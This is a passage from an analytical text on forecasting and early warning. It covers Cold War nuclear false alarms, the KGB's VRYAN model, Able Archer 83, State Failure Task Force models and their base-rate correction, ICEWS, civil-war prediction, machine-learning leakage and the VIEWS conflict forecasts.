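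Precautions could also continue after a warning had been judged false. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, since by then staff at all four posts believed the data were false. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Soviet officers watching for signs of an American attack might have noticed these movements without knowing the reason for them. When journalists asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

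According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes for organisational failures. He also argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, worried that plans to launch missiles before an incoming attack landed had weakened the requirement to confirm the attack first. In 1985 testimony, GAO judged that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

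Five good outcomes are only weak evidence that the safeguards were excellent. The chance of five successes in a row is 95% if the safeguards work 99% of the time, and 59% if they work 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6, so the record barely helps to distinguish excellent safeguards from ones that would fail in one in ten serious alarms. It is better evidence against really poor safeguards, since ones that worked 60% of the time would have had only an 8% chance of the same run. All five false alarms also took place outside a direct military confrontation between the two countries, and in the three caused by computer faults, the real sensors were working and showed no attack.

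## The KGB's computer model of the risk of an American first strike

The officers at NORAD had minutes to judge whether an attack was already on its way. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, wanted to know much earlier whether the United States might launch one, and built a computer model to help. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack". Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a few pages of the 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the US president. The name, often shortened to RYAN, also covered a worldwide effort by Soviet-bloc spies to find signs of a coming attack. Here, VRYAN means the computer model and RYAN means the spying.

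### A score for Soviet power

According to the Board, the KGB began developing the model in the mid-1970s. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that without a computer it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States. The model, VRYAN, went online in 1979 with a database of 40,000 weighted elements, and about 200 KGB employees updated it. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received a monthly report.

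VRYAN scored the Soviet Union's combined military, economic and political power on a scale that fixed American power at 100. The model's experts believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and that 70 would give a desirable margin. They regarded 40 as critical. Some KGB officers had expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45.

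If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to the Board's next sentence, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors have blacked out the sentence's opening words, so outsiders can't tell who made the claim. This claim also fits badly with the Board's other findings. The model apparently had no link to any operational plan, and the Board saw no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it.

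The Board admitted that VRYAN's influence on the Politburo was unclear. It suspected that the leaders took the model seriously because it looked scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the model's output.

The model's figures are hard to check. Details of the model reached American intelligence in the spring of 1987, but censors have redacted their source. A 1988 American estimate called the information incomplete but "reliable" and "consistent". The consistency would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew that the reports came from more than one person.

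### Why 45 was not a probability

A score of 45 meant that Soviet power was 45% of American power, so the score was a risk index, not a threat probability. To convert it into a probability, the KGB needed to know how often a country with that score is attacked within, say, a year. Instead, it assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack once it had decisive overall superiority.

If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would fall from a safe 60 to 45. Whether that made an attack more likely would depend on what the Americans had added. Accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet silos might weaken the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, but new factories would not.

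Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued in September 1983 that the defending side would always have enough weapons left to inflict "unacceptable damage" in return. If he was right, a score of 45 might be no more dangerous than one of 60.

The Board thought that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. It cited American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But that is still about 1,500 nuclear warheads, and the simulations did not estimate how likely an attack was.

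Even Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982, seems to have doubted that the United States would strike first. The National Security Archive (2018) published a record of talks in which he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, though he added that he might be wrong. The remark reads more like an argument that American superiority would not lead to an attack than like a warning, although the National Security Archive treats it as ominous.

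The closest thing to a test of the premise was the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it did not attack the Soviet Union. By the method used earlier for events that have never happened, four years without an attack rule out only a yearly probability above about 53%. This evidence is very weak, but it does not support the premise.

Even if weakness did invite attack, the probability might have stayed low. Suppose the chance of an American attack was 0.2% a year when the score was 60, and five times as high, or 1% a year, when it was 45. A Politburo member told that the score was 45, and that 40 was critical, could easily have imagined a much higher probability.

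### What a test would have required

To validate VRYAN, the KGB would have needed scores for many pairs of rival states, including pairs that never fought, so that it could count how often an attack followed at each level. The thresholds would have had some basis if, for example, attacks had followed in 1 year out of 200 at scores above 60 and in 1 year out of 20 at scores below 40. The KGB would also have needed to test the model out of sample, by setting its weights on some cases and trying them on others, and to check that it predicted attacks better than a constant forecast of the base rate.

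Even a model that passed these tests would have been validated mainly on conventional wars, so applying it to a nuclear first strike would still have meant assuming that its accuracy carried over.

The Board had heard that VRYAN's elements were based on the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. The evidence for this is thin, because the Board had not seen the elements and its report gives the claim only one sentence. If the claim is correct, the model had the wrong kind of data, since the factors that decide who wins a long war need not explain who starts one. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although its economy was much smaller, and a rule that superiority leads to attack would not have predicted this.

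One war also cannot determine 40,000 weights. Suppose a model uses only steel output and troop numbers, and the winner of the last war had 1.5 times as much of both as the loser. Any split of the weight between steel and troops fits that result equally well. Now suppose a country has half its rival's steel and twice its troops. Its score is 50 if all the weight is on steel and 200 if it is all on troops. The past war can't show which score is right, and with thousands of factors there are far more ways to fit the same history.

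The model probably owed some of its appeal to the memory of Germany's surprise invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) describes a CIA history that cites a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked with the KGB on RYAN. He said his Soviet counterparts were obsessed with the parallel between 1941 and 1983. The invasion was good evidence that Soviet leaders could miss a coming attack. But it was one case, and people remembered it because the attack came. To estimate how often weakness leads to an attack, the KGB also needed cases in which a weak country had a strong rival and was not attacked.

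### Operation RYAN and its reports

In speeches in March and May 1981, Andropov told KGB officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive published both speeches from Ukrainian KGB files. Neither speech names the operation, RYAN, but they support much of what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, had said about it. Researchers had previously relied heavily on his word. Unredacted (2014) reports from East German files that the KGB received money for 300 new posts to watch for a Western first strike.

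In February 1983, Moscow sent its stations in NATO countries a list of seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where government leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Other requests covered gold movements on Wall Street, sales of rare paintings and activity at slaughterhouses. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

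Jones points out that Gordievsky and his co-author published only the first page of this directive in facsimile, so the rest depends on their English translation. There is some independent support for it from October 1983, when Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some officers abroad reported on assignments every two weeks.

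The London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was imminent, according to the Board, but they sent what they could find because Moscow kept asking. In March 1984 the station took a British newspaper story about a cruise-missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports did not normally name their sources, so headquarters could not easily tell that the report came from a newspaper. When London reported a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

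A report that officers must send every two weeks will arrive whether or not anyone is planning an attack, so its arrival has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The contents of the reports were often weak evidence too. Suppose an officer can find a story about blood donors in 90% of ordinary fortnights and in 95% of fortnights before an attack. The likelihood ratio is 95 / 90, or 1.06, so twenty such reports multiply the odds of an attack by only about three, even if they are independent. If an attack comes once in 500 years, the chance of one in a given fortnight is about 1 in 13,000, and the twenty reports raise it to about 1 in 4,400. An analyst who thought that each report doubled the odds would multiply them by more than a million and put the chance of an attack at 99%.

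The National Security Archive judges many of the listed indicators very poor, but thinks that watching missile depots, communication lines and the people who make nuclear decisions might have shown whether an attack was near. The KGB could even have learned something from blood stocks if it had known their normal level and watched for sudden changes. Compulsory reports could also have helped by recording that nothing unusual had happened, but Moscow's praise and reminders gave officers a reason to find something.

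The Board describes the result as a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. American intelligence may also have contributed. The FBI noted that agencies running double agents had sometimes passed on material that the Soviets could have read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

Wolf recognized part of the problem in a 1984 note, in which he worried about false indicators and called for "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex". He wanted constant assessments of whether events amounted to a crisis, which the list of indicators alone could not show.

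### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. The exercise used new communication procedures and, for the first time, simulated NATO's move from normal readiness through several stages of alert.

The Soviet reaction was unusual. According to the Board, Soviet forces put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and suspended all flights except intelligence missions. Moscow also asked its spies in Western Europe to look for signs of a coming attack. Much of the Board's evidence on these movements is still redacted. The alert appears to have ended on 11 November.

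In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded in a formal estimate that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The agencies attributed the talk of war mainly to a propaganda campaign against American policies, and repeated the judgement in August.

They held this view because the Soviet Union wanted to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe, and because American analysts saw no alert across all Soviet forces. But the Board called the estimates overconfident, because the analysts had admitted how little they knew about Soviet leaders' thinking. It also pointed out that nobody had seen a force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so analysts could not be sure what one would look like. When analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed.

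Suppose that the agencies had a 50% chance of detecting the preparations that frightened leaders would order, and would detect none if the leaders were not frightened. Detecting nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 50% probability that the leaders were frightened to 33%, still too high to justify "we believe strongly".

In a June 1984 memorandum to President Reagan, CIA director William Casey took the Soviet behaviour more seriously. He distinguished political bluster from actions that required real sacrifices. For example, the Politburo had kept army trucks and soldiers away from the harvest for the first time since 1968. A government that only wants to frighten foreigners can do so more easily with speeches, so preparations that require sacrifices are better evidence of fear. They aren't conclusive, because they could also be part of a long-planned effort to improve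 the armed forces.

Evidence that emerged later supports each side, and Jones concludes that the war scare was both propaganda and real fear. Jones quotes notes from a Politburo meeting in August 1983 at which Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, called for "diplomatic propaganda actions" against the missile deployment. But Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, remembered Andropov as probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed that an attack could come at any moment.

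Soviet officers' recollections also differ. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev later said that he had felt no immediate threat of war and did not remember Able Archer, though forgetting the name means little because Soviet officers knew the exercise as part of a larger series called Autumn Forge. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces, told an interviewer that his forces had gone on combat alert. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a real attack. The National Security Archive, which takes the war scare seriously, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

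Some historians doubt much more of the story. Jones quotes a description of research on the war scare as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis". According to one revisionist reading of the East German files, RYAN did not become operational until 1984, too late to give any warning during Able Archer.

The dates of some documents fit that argument. The Stasi (1984), East Germany's security ministry, recorded in August 1984 that the KGB had developed a new system for detecting preparations for a first strike. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a KGB catalogue of attack indicators dated November 1984. However, Kryuchkov's remark to Wolf shows that some officers were reporting every two weeks before Able Archer. Most likely, the KGB was collecting reports in 1983 but had not finished the system for assessing them. The evidence for the military alert is therefore much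 stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, and nothing published so far connects the alert to a VRYAN score.

### Separating probability from harm

The Board wanted intelligence agencies to stop giving a single conclusion when the evidence was poor and the stakes were high. It proposed a comparative risk assessment, in which analysts would set out each major interpretation and give it two weights. The first is a rough probability, even one as loose as "slightly better than even". The second is the harm that would follow if the government rejected the interpretation and it turned out to be true.

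The table applies this to the Board's three interpretations of the war scare, with invented numbers.

| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders were using propaganda to stop American weapons | 55% | 10 | 5.5 |
| Soviet leaders were exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and economic failure | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Soviet leaders feared a first strike | 20% | 100 | 20 |

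Real fear is the least likely explanation in the table, but it deserves the most attention because a provocative exercise might lead to war if Soviet leaders were afraid and Washington ignored their fear. This applies the cost-loss rule's reasoning to competing explanations.

Separating the likelihood of an attack from the harm of missing one would have helped the KGB too. Andropov's order "not to miss" an attack reflected only how terrible it would be to miss one. An analyst who recorded the two separately could have reported that an attack was very unlikely but that the KGB should keep watching for one, without having to present a blood drive as a sign of war.

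A weakness of the method is that the harm column depends on judgement, so someone who enters a large enough number can make any rumour the top priority. The Board also made the choice look easier than it was by arguing that wrongly believing that the Soviets were afraid was unlikely to have increased the risk of war. That may be true, but the mistake carried other risks. If the fear was a bluff to stop the missiles, cancelling them would have rewarded it. Some American officials suspected the British Foreign Office, which took the war scare seriously, of using it to delay the deployment.

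It is therefore better to assess the harm of each possible response. Removing a provocative feature from an exercise does little harm under any of the three interpretations, so a 20% chance that the fear is real is enough to justify it. Cancelling a missile deployment would require much stronger evidence.

The Board also endorsed an earlier panel's recommendation that every estimate list future events that would change its conclusions. Such a list could have helped readers of the August 1984 estimate, which explained the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts as part of a one-time exercise. The posts stayed in operation long after the exercise ended. If the estimate had said that they should close when the exercise did, readers would have known that the explanation had failed.

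## Statistical models of state failure and civil war

Soviet experts apparently built their model on the memory of one war. In the 1990s the US government began estimating the risk that states would collapse from within. Many countries had broken down since the 1950s, so it had a much better record to learn from. Researchers could fit a model to some of those cases and test it on others, which nobody can do for a nuclear first strike. Even so, the models were worse than several of the best-known tests suggested.

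### The State Failure Task Force

The US government set up the State Failure Task Force in 1994 at the request of Vice President Al Gore, and academics working as consultants to the CIA led it. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) was the first independent scholarly evaluation of its forecasts. State failure meant the collapse of a central government's authority to impose order, and the task force counted civil and revolutionary wars, genocides, politicides (mass killings of political opponents) and disruptive regime changes. A single probability therefore covered events as different as a genocide and the overthrow of an elected government, which call for very different preparations.

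The records went back to 1955 and held 1,231 variables, though many were recoded versions of others. The task force left out countries with fewer than half a million people and, on the government's orders, the United States. King (2005) argued in *State Failure*, a few days after Hurricane Katrina, that the United States had for a time met the task force's definition of state failure. A third of the New Orleans police had not turned up for work. He doubted that either the task force's model or his own could have forecast this failure.

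To save work, the task force borrowed the case-control design from epidemiology. It compared every state failure on record with a random sample of country-years (one country in one year) without a failure. This required data on a few hundred country-years instead of several thousand. Because failures are so rare, most of the remaining country-years would have added little.

The best-known version of the model used only infant mortality, openness to trade and the level of democracy. The task force said the model classified about two-thirds of past cases correctly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases were failures. If a quarter were, always predicting "no failure" would have been correct 75% of the time.

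The share of alarms that are correct depends even more on the sample. Suppose the model correctly classified two-thirds of the failures and two-thirds of the other cases. In a sample with 25% failures, 40% of its alarms would be correct. If only 2% of all country-years had a failure, the share would fall to about 4% across all of them.

### King and Zeng's correction

A case-control sample contains far too many failures by design, so a model fitted to it starts from the wrong base rate. King and Zeng found that the task force had never corrected for this, and that its reported probabilities were too large as a result. The correction takes one line:

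*corrected odds = model's odds × (true base-rate odds / sample odds)*

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The model's odds are the odds of failure in the sample multiplied by a likelihood ratio for the country's circumstances. Dividing by the sample odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that ratio by the true overall odds of failure gives the country's odds at the correct base rate.

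Suppose the model gives a country a 50% chance of failure, when 25% of the sample are failures and the true rate is 2%. The model's odds are 1, the true odds are 2/98 (0.0204) and the sample odds are 25/75 (0.333). Multiplying the model's odds by the true odds and dividing by the sample odds gives corrected odds of 0.061, a probability of about 5.8%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 country-years, 200 end in failure and 9,800 do not. The researchers keep all 200 failures and draw 600 of the others, so each of the 600 represents about 16.33 country-years. Suppose 80 cases in the sample resemble the country in question, and 40 of them failed. The model's estimated risk of failure is 50%. But the 40 that did not fail represent about 653 country-years in the full record, so the failure rate among similar cases there is 40 out of 693, or 5.8%.

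In King's two examples, the correction lowered the task force's reported chance of failure from 72% to 11% for Brazil and from 45% to 4% for Somalia. Both corrections multiply the odds by about 0.047, the factor expected if failures made up a quarter of the sample and the true rate were about 1.6%. On that assumption, Brazil's corrected risk was still seven times the average, so the warning remained useful even though failure was far from more likely than not.

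The uncorrected numbers also distort comparisons between countries. If the model gives one country 50% and another 25%, the first looks twice as likely to fail. The corrected figures are 5.8% and 2%, which make the first country almost three times as likely to fail. The task force told King and Zeng that it had sometimes calculated relative risks from odds ratios, which the sampling does not distort, but it had never mentioned this in its publications.

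The task force classed a country as a likely failure when the model's output passed 0.26, which corrects to a probability of about 1.6%. By the cost-loss rule, acting at 1.6% makes sense if missing a failure is about 60 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A true threshold of 25% would imply a ratio of three. King and Zeng thought it conceivable that the task force had meant three, but they added that even 60 might be too low for people living in a high-risk country.

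The mistake would not have shown up in the AUC, because the correction leaves the countries in the same order. It would not have changed a list of the twenty most fragile states, but it could have badly misled an official who compared 72% with the cost of an evacuation.

King and Zeng also replaced the task force's model with a committee of 13 small neural networks, added variables and handled missing data differently. By their ranking, the correction altered the results more than any of these changes. They praised the task force's data as the best and most carefully collected on the subject, and pointed out that readers could correct the task force's published probabilities with a hand calculator.

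### The successor model

The State Failure Task Force later became the Political Instability Task Force. A Council on Foreign Relations working paper describes the task force's aim as anticipating serious instability two years in advance, and attributes its past low profile largely to its links with American intelligence.

The Political Instability Task Force's best-known model appears in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010). It uses four variables: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. Using data from around the world for 1955 to 2003, the team tested whether the model could distinguish countries where instability began from those that stayed stable, based on information from two years earlier. They reported an accuracy of over 80%. They also imitated real forecasting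 by fitting the model to earlier years and ranking countries by risk in later ones. The same variables worked for civil wars and for non-violent reversals of democracy, which suggests that the two have causes in common.

Even with 80% accuracy, the model can raise many false alarms. If it correctly classifies 80% of the countries about to fail and 80% of the rest, and 2% of 160 countries (about three) fail in a given year, it would flag about 34 countries, of which two or three would fail. Narrowing 160 countries to 34 is useful for deciding where to post a few extra analysts, but it would not justify evacuating 34 embassies.

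Slides published by NSI (2020), a research company, show that structural models miss about 20% of state failures and that their accuracy has varied since the 1950s. These models rely on conditions such as infant mortality, which hardly change from one month to the next. They can therefore identify countries that are prone to collapse, but are little help in judging whether this month is more dangerous than last month.

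### ICEWS

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) was an attempt to add the missing timing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it, and the arms company Lockheed Martin coordinated it. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the part that a team at Duke University built. That part covered 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, with about half the world's population, and produced monthly forecasts of rebellion, insurgency, ethnic violence, domestic crisis and international crisis up to three months ahead.

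The Duke team added data from news stories to its models. Software processed stories from more than 200 sources and recorded who had done what to whom, such as a government threatening an opposition party. In informal checks, over 70% of its codings were correct, compared with 50% for earlier software and about 80% for people at best. The team combined these events with slower-changing variables and let the effects differ between groups of countries. For instance, hostile words between government and opposition raised the estimated chance of rebellion most where one or two ethnic groups were shut out of power.

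On data held back for testing, the AUC ranged from 0.92 for ethnic violence to 0.98 for international crises. The team called the predictions highly accurate. But the models forecast whether a crisis would be present in a given month, not just whether a new one would begin, and including months when an existing crisis continued made a high AUC easier to get.

The team also calculated the chance of any crisis at all by multiplying together the chances that each of the five crises would *not* occur and subtracting the product from 1. If each crisis has a 25% chance, this gives 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Ward and colleagues found that the combined figure predicted too many crises, and explained this by the way modest probabilities add up. That explanation is incomplete, because 76% is correct if the five probabilities are calibrated and the crises are independent. The formula gives too high a figure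 when crises tend to occur together, as an insurgency and a rebellion in one country surely do. If all five always coincided, the chance of any crisis would be only 25%.

The team also tested the model on insurgency data for the first three months of 2011, which they had not seen while building it. The model gave its highest probabilities to India and the Philippines, both of which had insurgencies. Both countries had been fighting Maoist rebels for years, so neither prediction was new information.

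It also gave high probabilities to Bangladesh, Laos, Indonesia and Nepal, none of which had an insurgency according to the project's own coding. The team counted only Nepal as a false alarm, because some insurgency-related events had occurred in the other three. If forecasters can decide afterwards that lesser violence counts, almost any warning about a troubled country will be scored as correct.

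### A famous model put to the test

*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) began by testing the model from James Fearon and David Laitin's 2003 article on the causes of civil war. That article was among the most cited in political science, with over 3,000 citations by 2013. The model related the start of a civil war to income, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and other conditions. Fearon and Laitin had built it to explain wars and had not tested it on later ones.

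Ward and colleagues used each country's probability for 1999 to forecast the next ten years, in which 40 civil wars began. The AUC over the decade was 0.65, not far above chance, even though many of the variables were statistically significant. A statistically significant relationship is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but it can still be too weak to separate the countries about to have a war from the rest. The Brier score of 0.03 was only as good as the score from forecasting the base rate of 3% every time.

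They also concluded that the model vastly overpredicted, because its probabilities added up to 81 onsets when there had been 40. This conclusion is much weaker, because the researchers compared cumulative probabilities with outcomes in single years. Nigeria's probability was 15% for 2000, and they let it accumulate for as long as no war began, so it reached 54% for 2004. That is the chance of a war beginning at some time in the five years, but they compared it with whether one began in 2004. For 2000, the only year in which nothing had accumulated, the model's probabilities added up to 1.9 onsets, and there were 3. Ten years at 1.9 would give 19 onsets, about half of the 40 that occurred, which suggests that the yearly probabilities were too low.

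Accumulation explains the poor discrimination less well, because it mostly preserves the ranking of countries within a year, and the AUC for single years still ranged from 0.43 to 0.75.

### Moving the threshold

Ward and colleagues turned the probabilities from two models into alarms at four thresholds and published the results. One was the Fearon and Laitin model, and the other was their own new model, which forecast month by month whether a country would be at civil war. The shares of alarms that were real can be calculated from their counts.

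| Threshold | Fearon and Laitin: onsets found (of 40) | False alarms (of 1,270) | Share of alarms real | Ward and colleagues: war months found (of 286) | False alarms (of 1,781) | Share of alarms real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 199 | 33 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 29 | 6% | 232 | 61 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 245 | 6% | 245 | 117 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 495 | 5% | 261 | 163 | 62% |

Lowering a model's alarm threshold can only add alarms, so it catches at least as many wars as before but usually raises more false alarms. A vendor who announces a higher hit rate may have simply lowered the threshold without changing the model.

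Lowering the newer model's alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 found 33 more war months and added 28 false alarms, which is worthwhile for almost any user. Lowering it again to 0.1 found 13 more war months and added 56 false alarms, or about four for each war month. The second step is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding a war month outweighs the harm of about four false alarms. An agency that responds to an alarm by rereading its evacuation plan would surely choose the lower threshold, but one that responds by flying out its staff might not.

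No threshold works well for the Fearon and Laitin model. At a threshold of 0.1, it flags 38% of the onsets and 19% of the other country-years, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2. Changing the threshold trades missed onsets against false alarms without adding information to the model.

Subtracting one row of the table from the next also gives a rough check of calibration, which needs no data beyond the published counts. For the newer model, it looks like this:

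| Model's probability | Country-months | With a civil war | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 232 | 199 | 86% |
| 30% to 50% | 61 | 33 | 54% |
| 10% to 30% | 69 | 13 | 19% |
| 5% to 10% | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Below 5% | 1,643 | 25 | 1.5% |

Some of the model's intermediate probabilities were too low. Civil war was present in 26% of the months the model rated at 5% to 10%, and in 54% of those it rated at 30% to 50%. In total, the model predicted 253 war months, and 286 occurred. These frequencies are less reliable than the number of months suggests, because one long war can account for a dozen months.

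### Wars under way and wars about to start

The newer model had an AUC of 0.98 on the test data. The researchers described it as highly accurate, with few false alarms and few missed wars, but their own list of the wars that began during the test period gives a very different impression.

| Country | Start of conflict | Model's probability that month |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
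| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |

The model missed the start of all four wars at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. Even at 0.05 it missed Libya and Syria, which it gave chances of about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 2,700. Libya's figure barely changed between the month before the war began and the month after. All 199 war months that the model found at the highest threshold therefore belonged to wars that were already under way or that it had already missed once.

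The model's design probably explains much of this. The researchers estimated a separate baseline for each country from its record since 1997, which works well for a country that has had years of fighting. Libya and Syria had been free of civil war in that period, so their baselines would have been very low, and reports of protests and shooting had to outweigh them.

The failure barely affected the overall scores. The four onsets together contribute less than 0.002 to the model's Brier score of 0.04, because they are only four of 2,067 cases.

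The model can be compared with a simple rule that next month will be like this month. If the four listed onsets were the only months in which war followed peace, the rule would have correctly predicted 282 of the 286 war months, compared with 199 for the model at its highest threshold. The rule would have raised false alarms only in the months just after a war ended. The comparison is not quite fair, because the rule looks one month ahead while the researchers were forecasting up to six. They declined to make any such comparison because a rule like this cannot be a theory of why wars begin. That limitation matters when explaining war, but it is a poor reason to leave the rule out of a test of accuracy. An embassy in Tripoli in February 2011 would have got a forecast of no war from both the model and the rule.

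Ward and colleagues published the list and conceded that the model was doing less well than its statistics suggested and had missed Libya. They thought one benefit of forecasting was that researchers find out what they got wrong.

### Leakage in machine-learning models

From the mid-2010s, researchers made more use of machine learning. In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues compared random forests with three established models of civil war onset and reported that the random forest predicted far better. Those models used logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of war by a fixed amount. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether income is below a certain level. It can detect patterns that logistic regression misses, including ones that exist only because of a mistake in preparing the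 data.

Such mistakes are often cases of leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model during training and inflates its test score. Two ways this can happen emerged in the argument over the 2016 result.

In 2019, Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg raised a problem with how researchers use cross-validation, a way of testing a model when data are scarce. The researcher divides the cases into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Researchers use this procedure both to estimate a finished model's accuracy and to tune a model by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best score. If they use the same round of cross-validation for both, they tend to overestimate the model's accuracy, because the best score is partly due to luck.

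Suppose a researcher tries fifty settings that all have a true AUC of 0.60, and chance typically moves each measured score by 0.04 in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best of the fifty will on average score about 0.69, then fall back to 0.60 on new data. Researchers can avoid being misled by testing the chosen setting on separate cases that played no part in the choice. When Neunhoeffer and Sternberg applied cross-validation correctly, they could not reproduce the 2016 findings. Ward and colleagues had warned of the same danger in 2012, calling it "second-order over-fitting", so they tested ICEWS on data that arrived after they had built the model.

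Yu Wang published a second critique in 2019, which also found fault with the comparison but reported good results for boosted trees, a related method. Muchlinski and colleagues replied that random forests still did better than logistic regression. At that stage, most of the critics accepted that there was an advantage and disagreed about its size.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, then reviewed the civil-war literature for a 2023 paper on leakage across the sciences. They examined four papers that claimed a clear advantage for complex models, including the one by Muchlinski and colleagues and Wang's critique of it, and found leakage in all four. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than the kind of logistic regression political scientists had used for decades.

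Missing data was a main source of the trouble. Records on poor and violent countries are full of gaps, which researchers fill with estimates, a step known as imputation. The software bases each estimate on similar cases. If a researcher runs it before separating the training and test cases, the estimates in the test cases can contain traces of information that should be kept from the model. The damage is greatest when the software also uses the outcome to make its estimates.

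An invented example shows how much this can inflate a model's score. Suppose that economic growth has no connection with civil war, and that the growth figure is missing for 90% of country-years. By chance, the recorded figures average 1.8% in years when a war began and 2.1% in the others. The software fills each gap with the average for cases with the same outcome, so every missing figure becomes exactly 1.8% if a war began that year and exactly 2.1% if not. A decision tree can learn to predict war when growth is exactly 1.8%. Its AUC on the test cases would be 0.995, although growth has no predictive value. If the researcher separates the test cases first and fills their gaps without using their outcomes, the AUC drops to 0.50, the score for guessing.

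The same mistake would also raise the AUC of a logistic regression, but by less, to about 0.91, because the model can only fit a steady trend, such as "lower growth, more war", and cannot single out one exact value. Leakage can therefore create a gap between two methods as well as inflate the scores of both, which makes it especially misleading in a paper meant to compare them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's catalogue includes other forms of leakage that are easy to introduce with conflict data. One is using a proxy for the outcome as a predictor. A model that predicts whether a war began in 1995 from the number of refugees in 1995 will score well because wars create refugees, but that number was not available at the start of the year. Another is splitting the records at random, which can put 1994 and 1996 of one country's war in the training set and 1995 in the test set. The model then only has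 to interpolate between years of the same war. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones avoids both problems, provided every input would have been available at the time of the forecast.

These results are dated. The better projects now publish forecasts at regular intervals and score them once the outcomes are known, rather than relying on scores from old data. The conflict early-warning system VIEWS does this every month.

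## VIEWS and the testing of conflict early-warning systems

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict. They have also invited other teams to forecast the same deaths and compared the results with those of very simple rules, which did remarkably well.

### How VIEWS makes its forecasts

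VIEWS began monthly forecasts for Africa in July 2018, according to ViEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022), and added the Middle East in 2021 with money from a UN regional commission. Its country forecasts now cover the whole world and extend up to three years ahead. It also makes forecasts for grid cells measuring half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 by 55 kilometres near the equator. Africa and the Middle East contain 13,110 of these cells.

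VIEWS mainly forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts these deaths, mostly from news reports. Unreported deaths are missing from the data used both to make the forecasts and to score them, so even a perfect score would show only that VIEWS can forecast recorded deaths.

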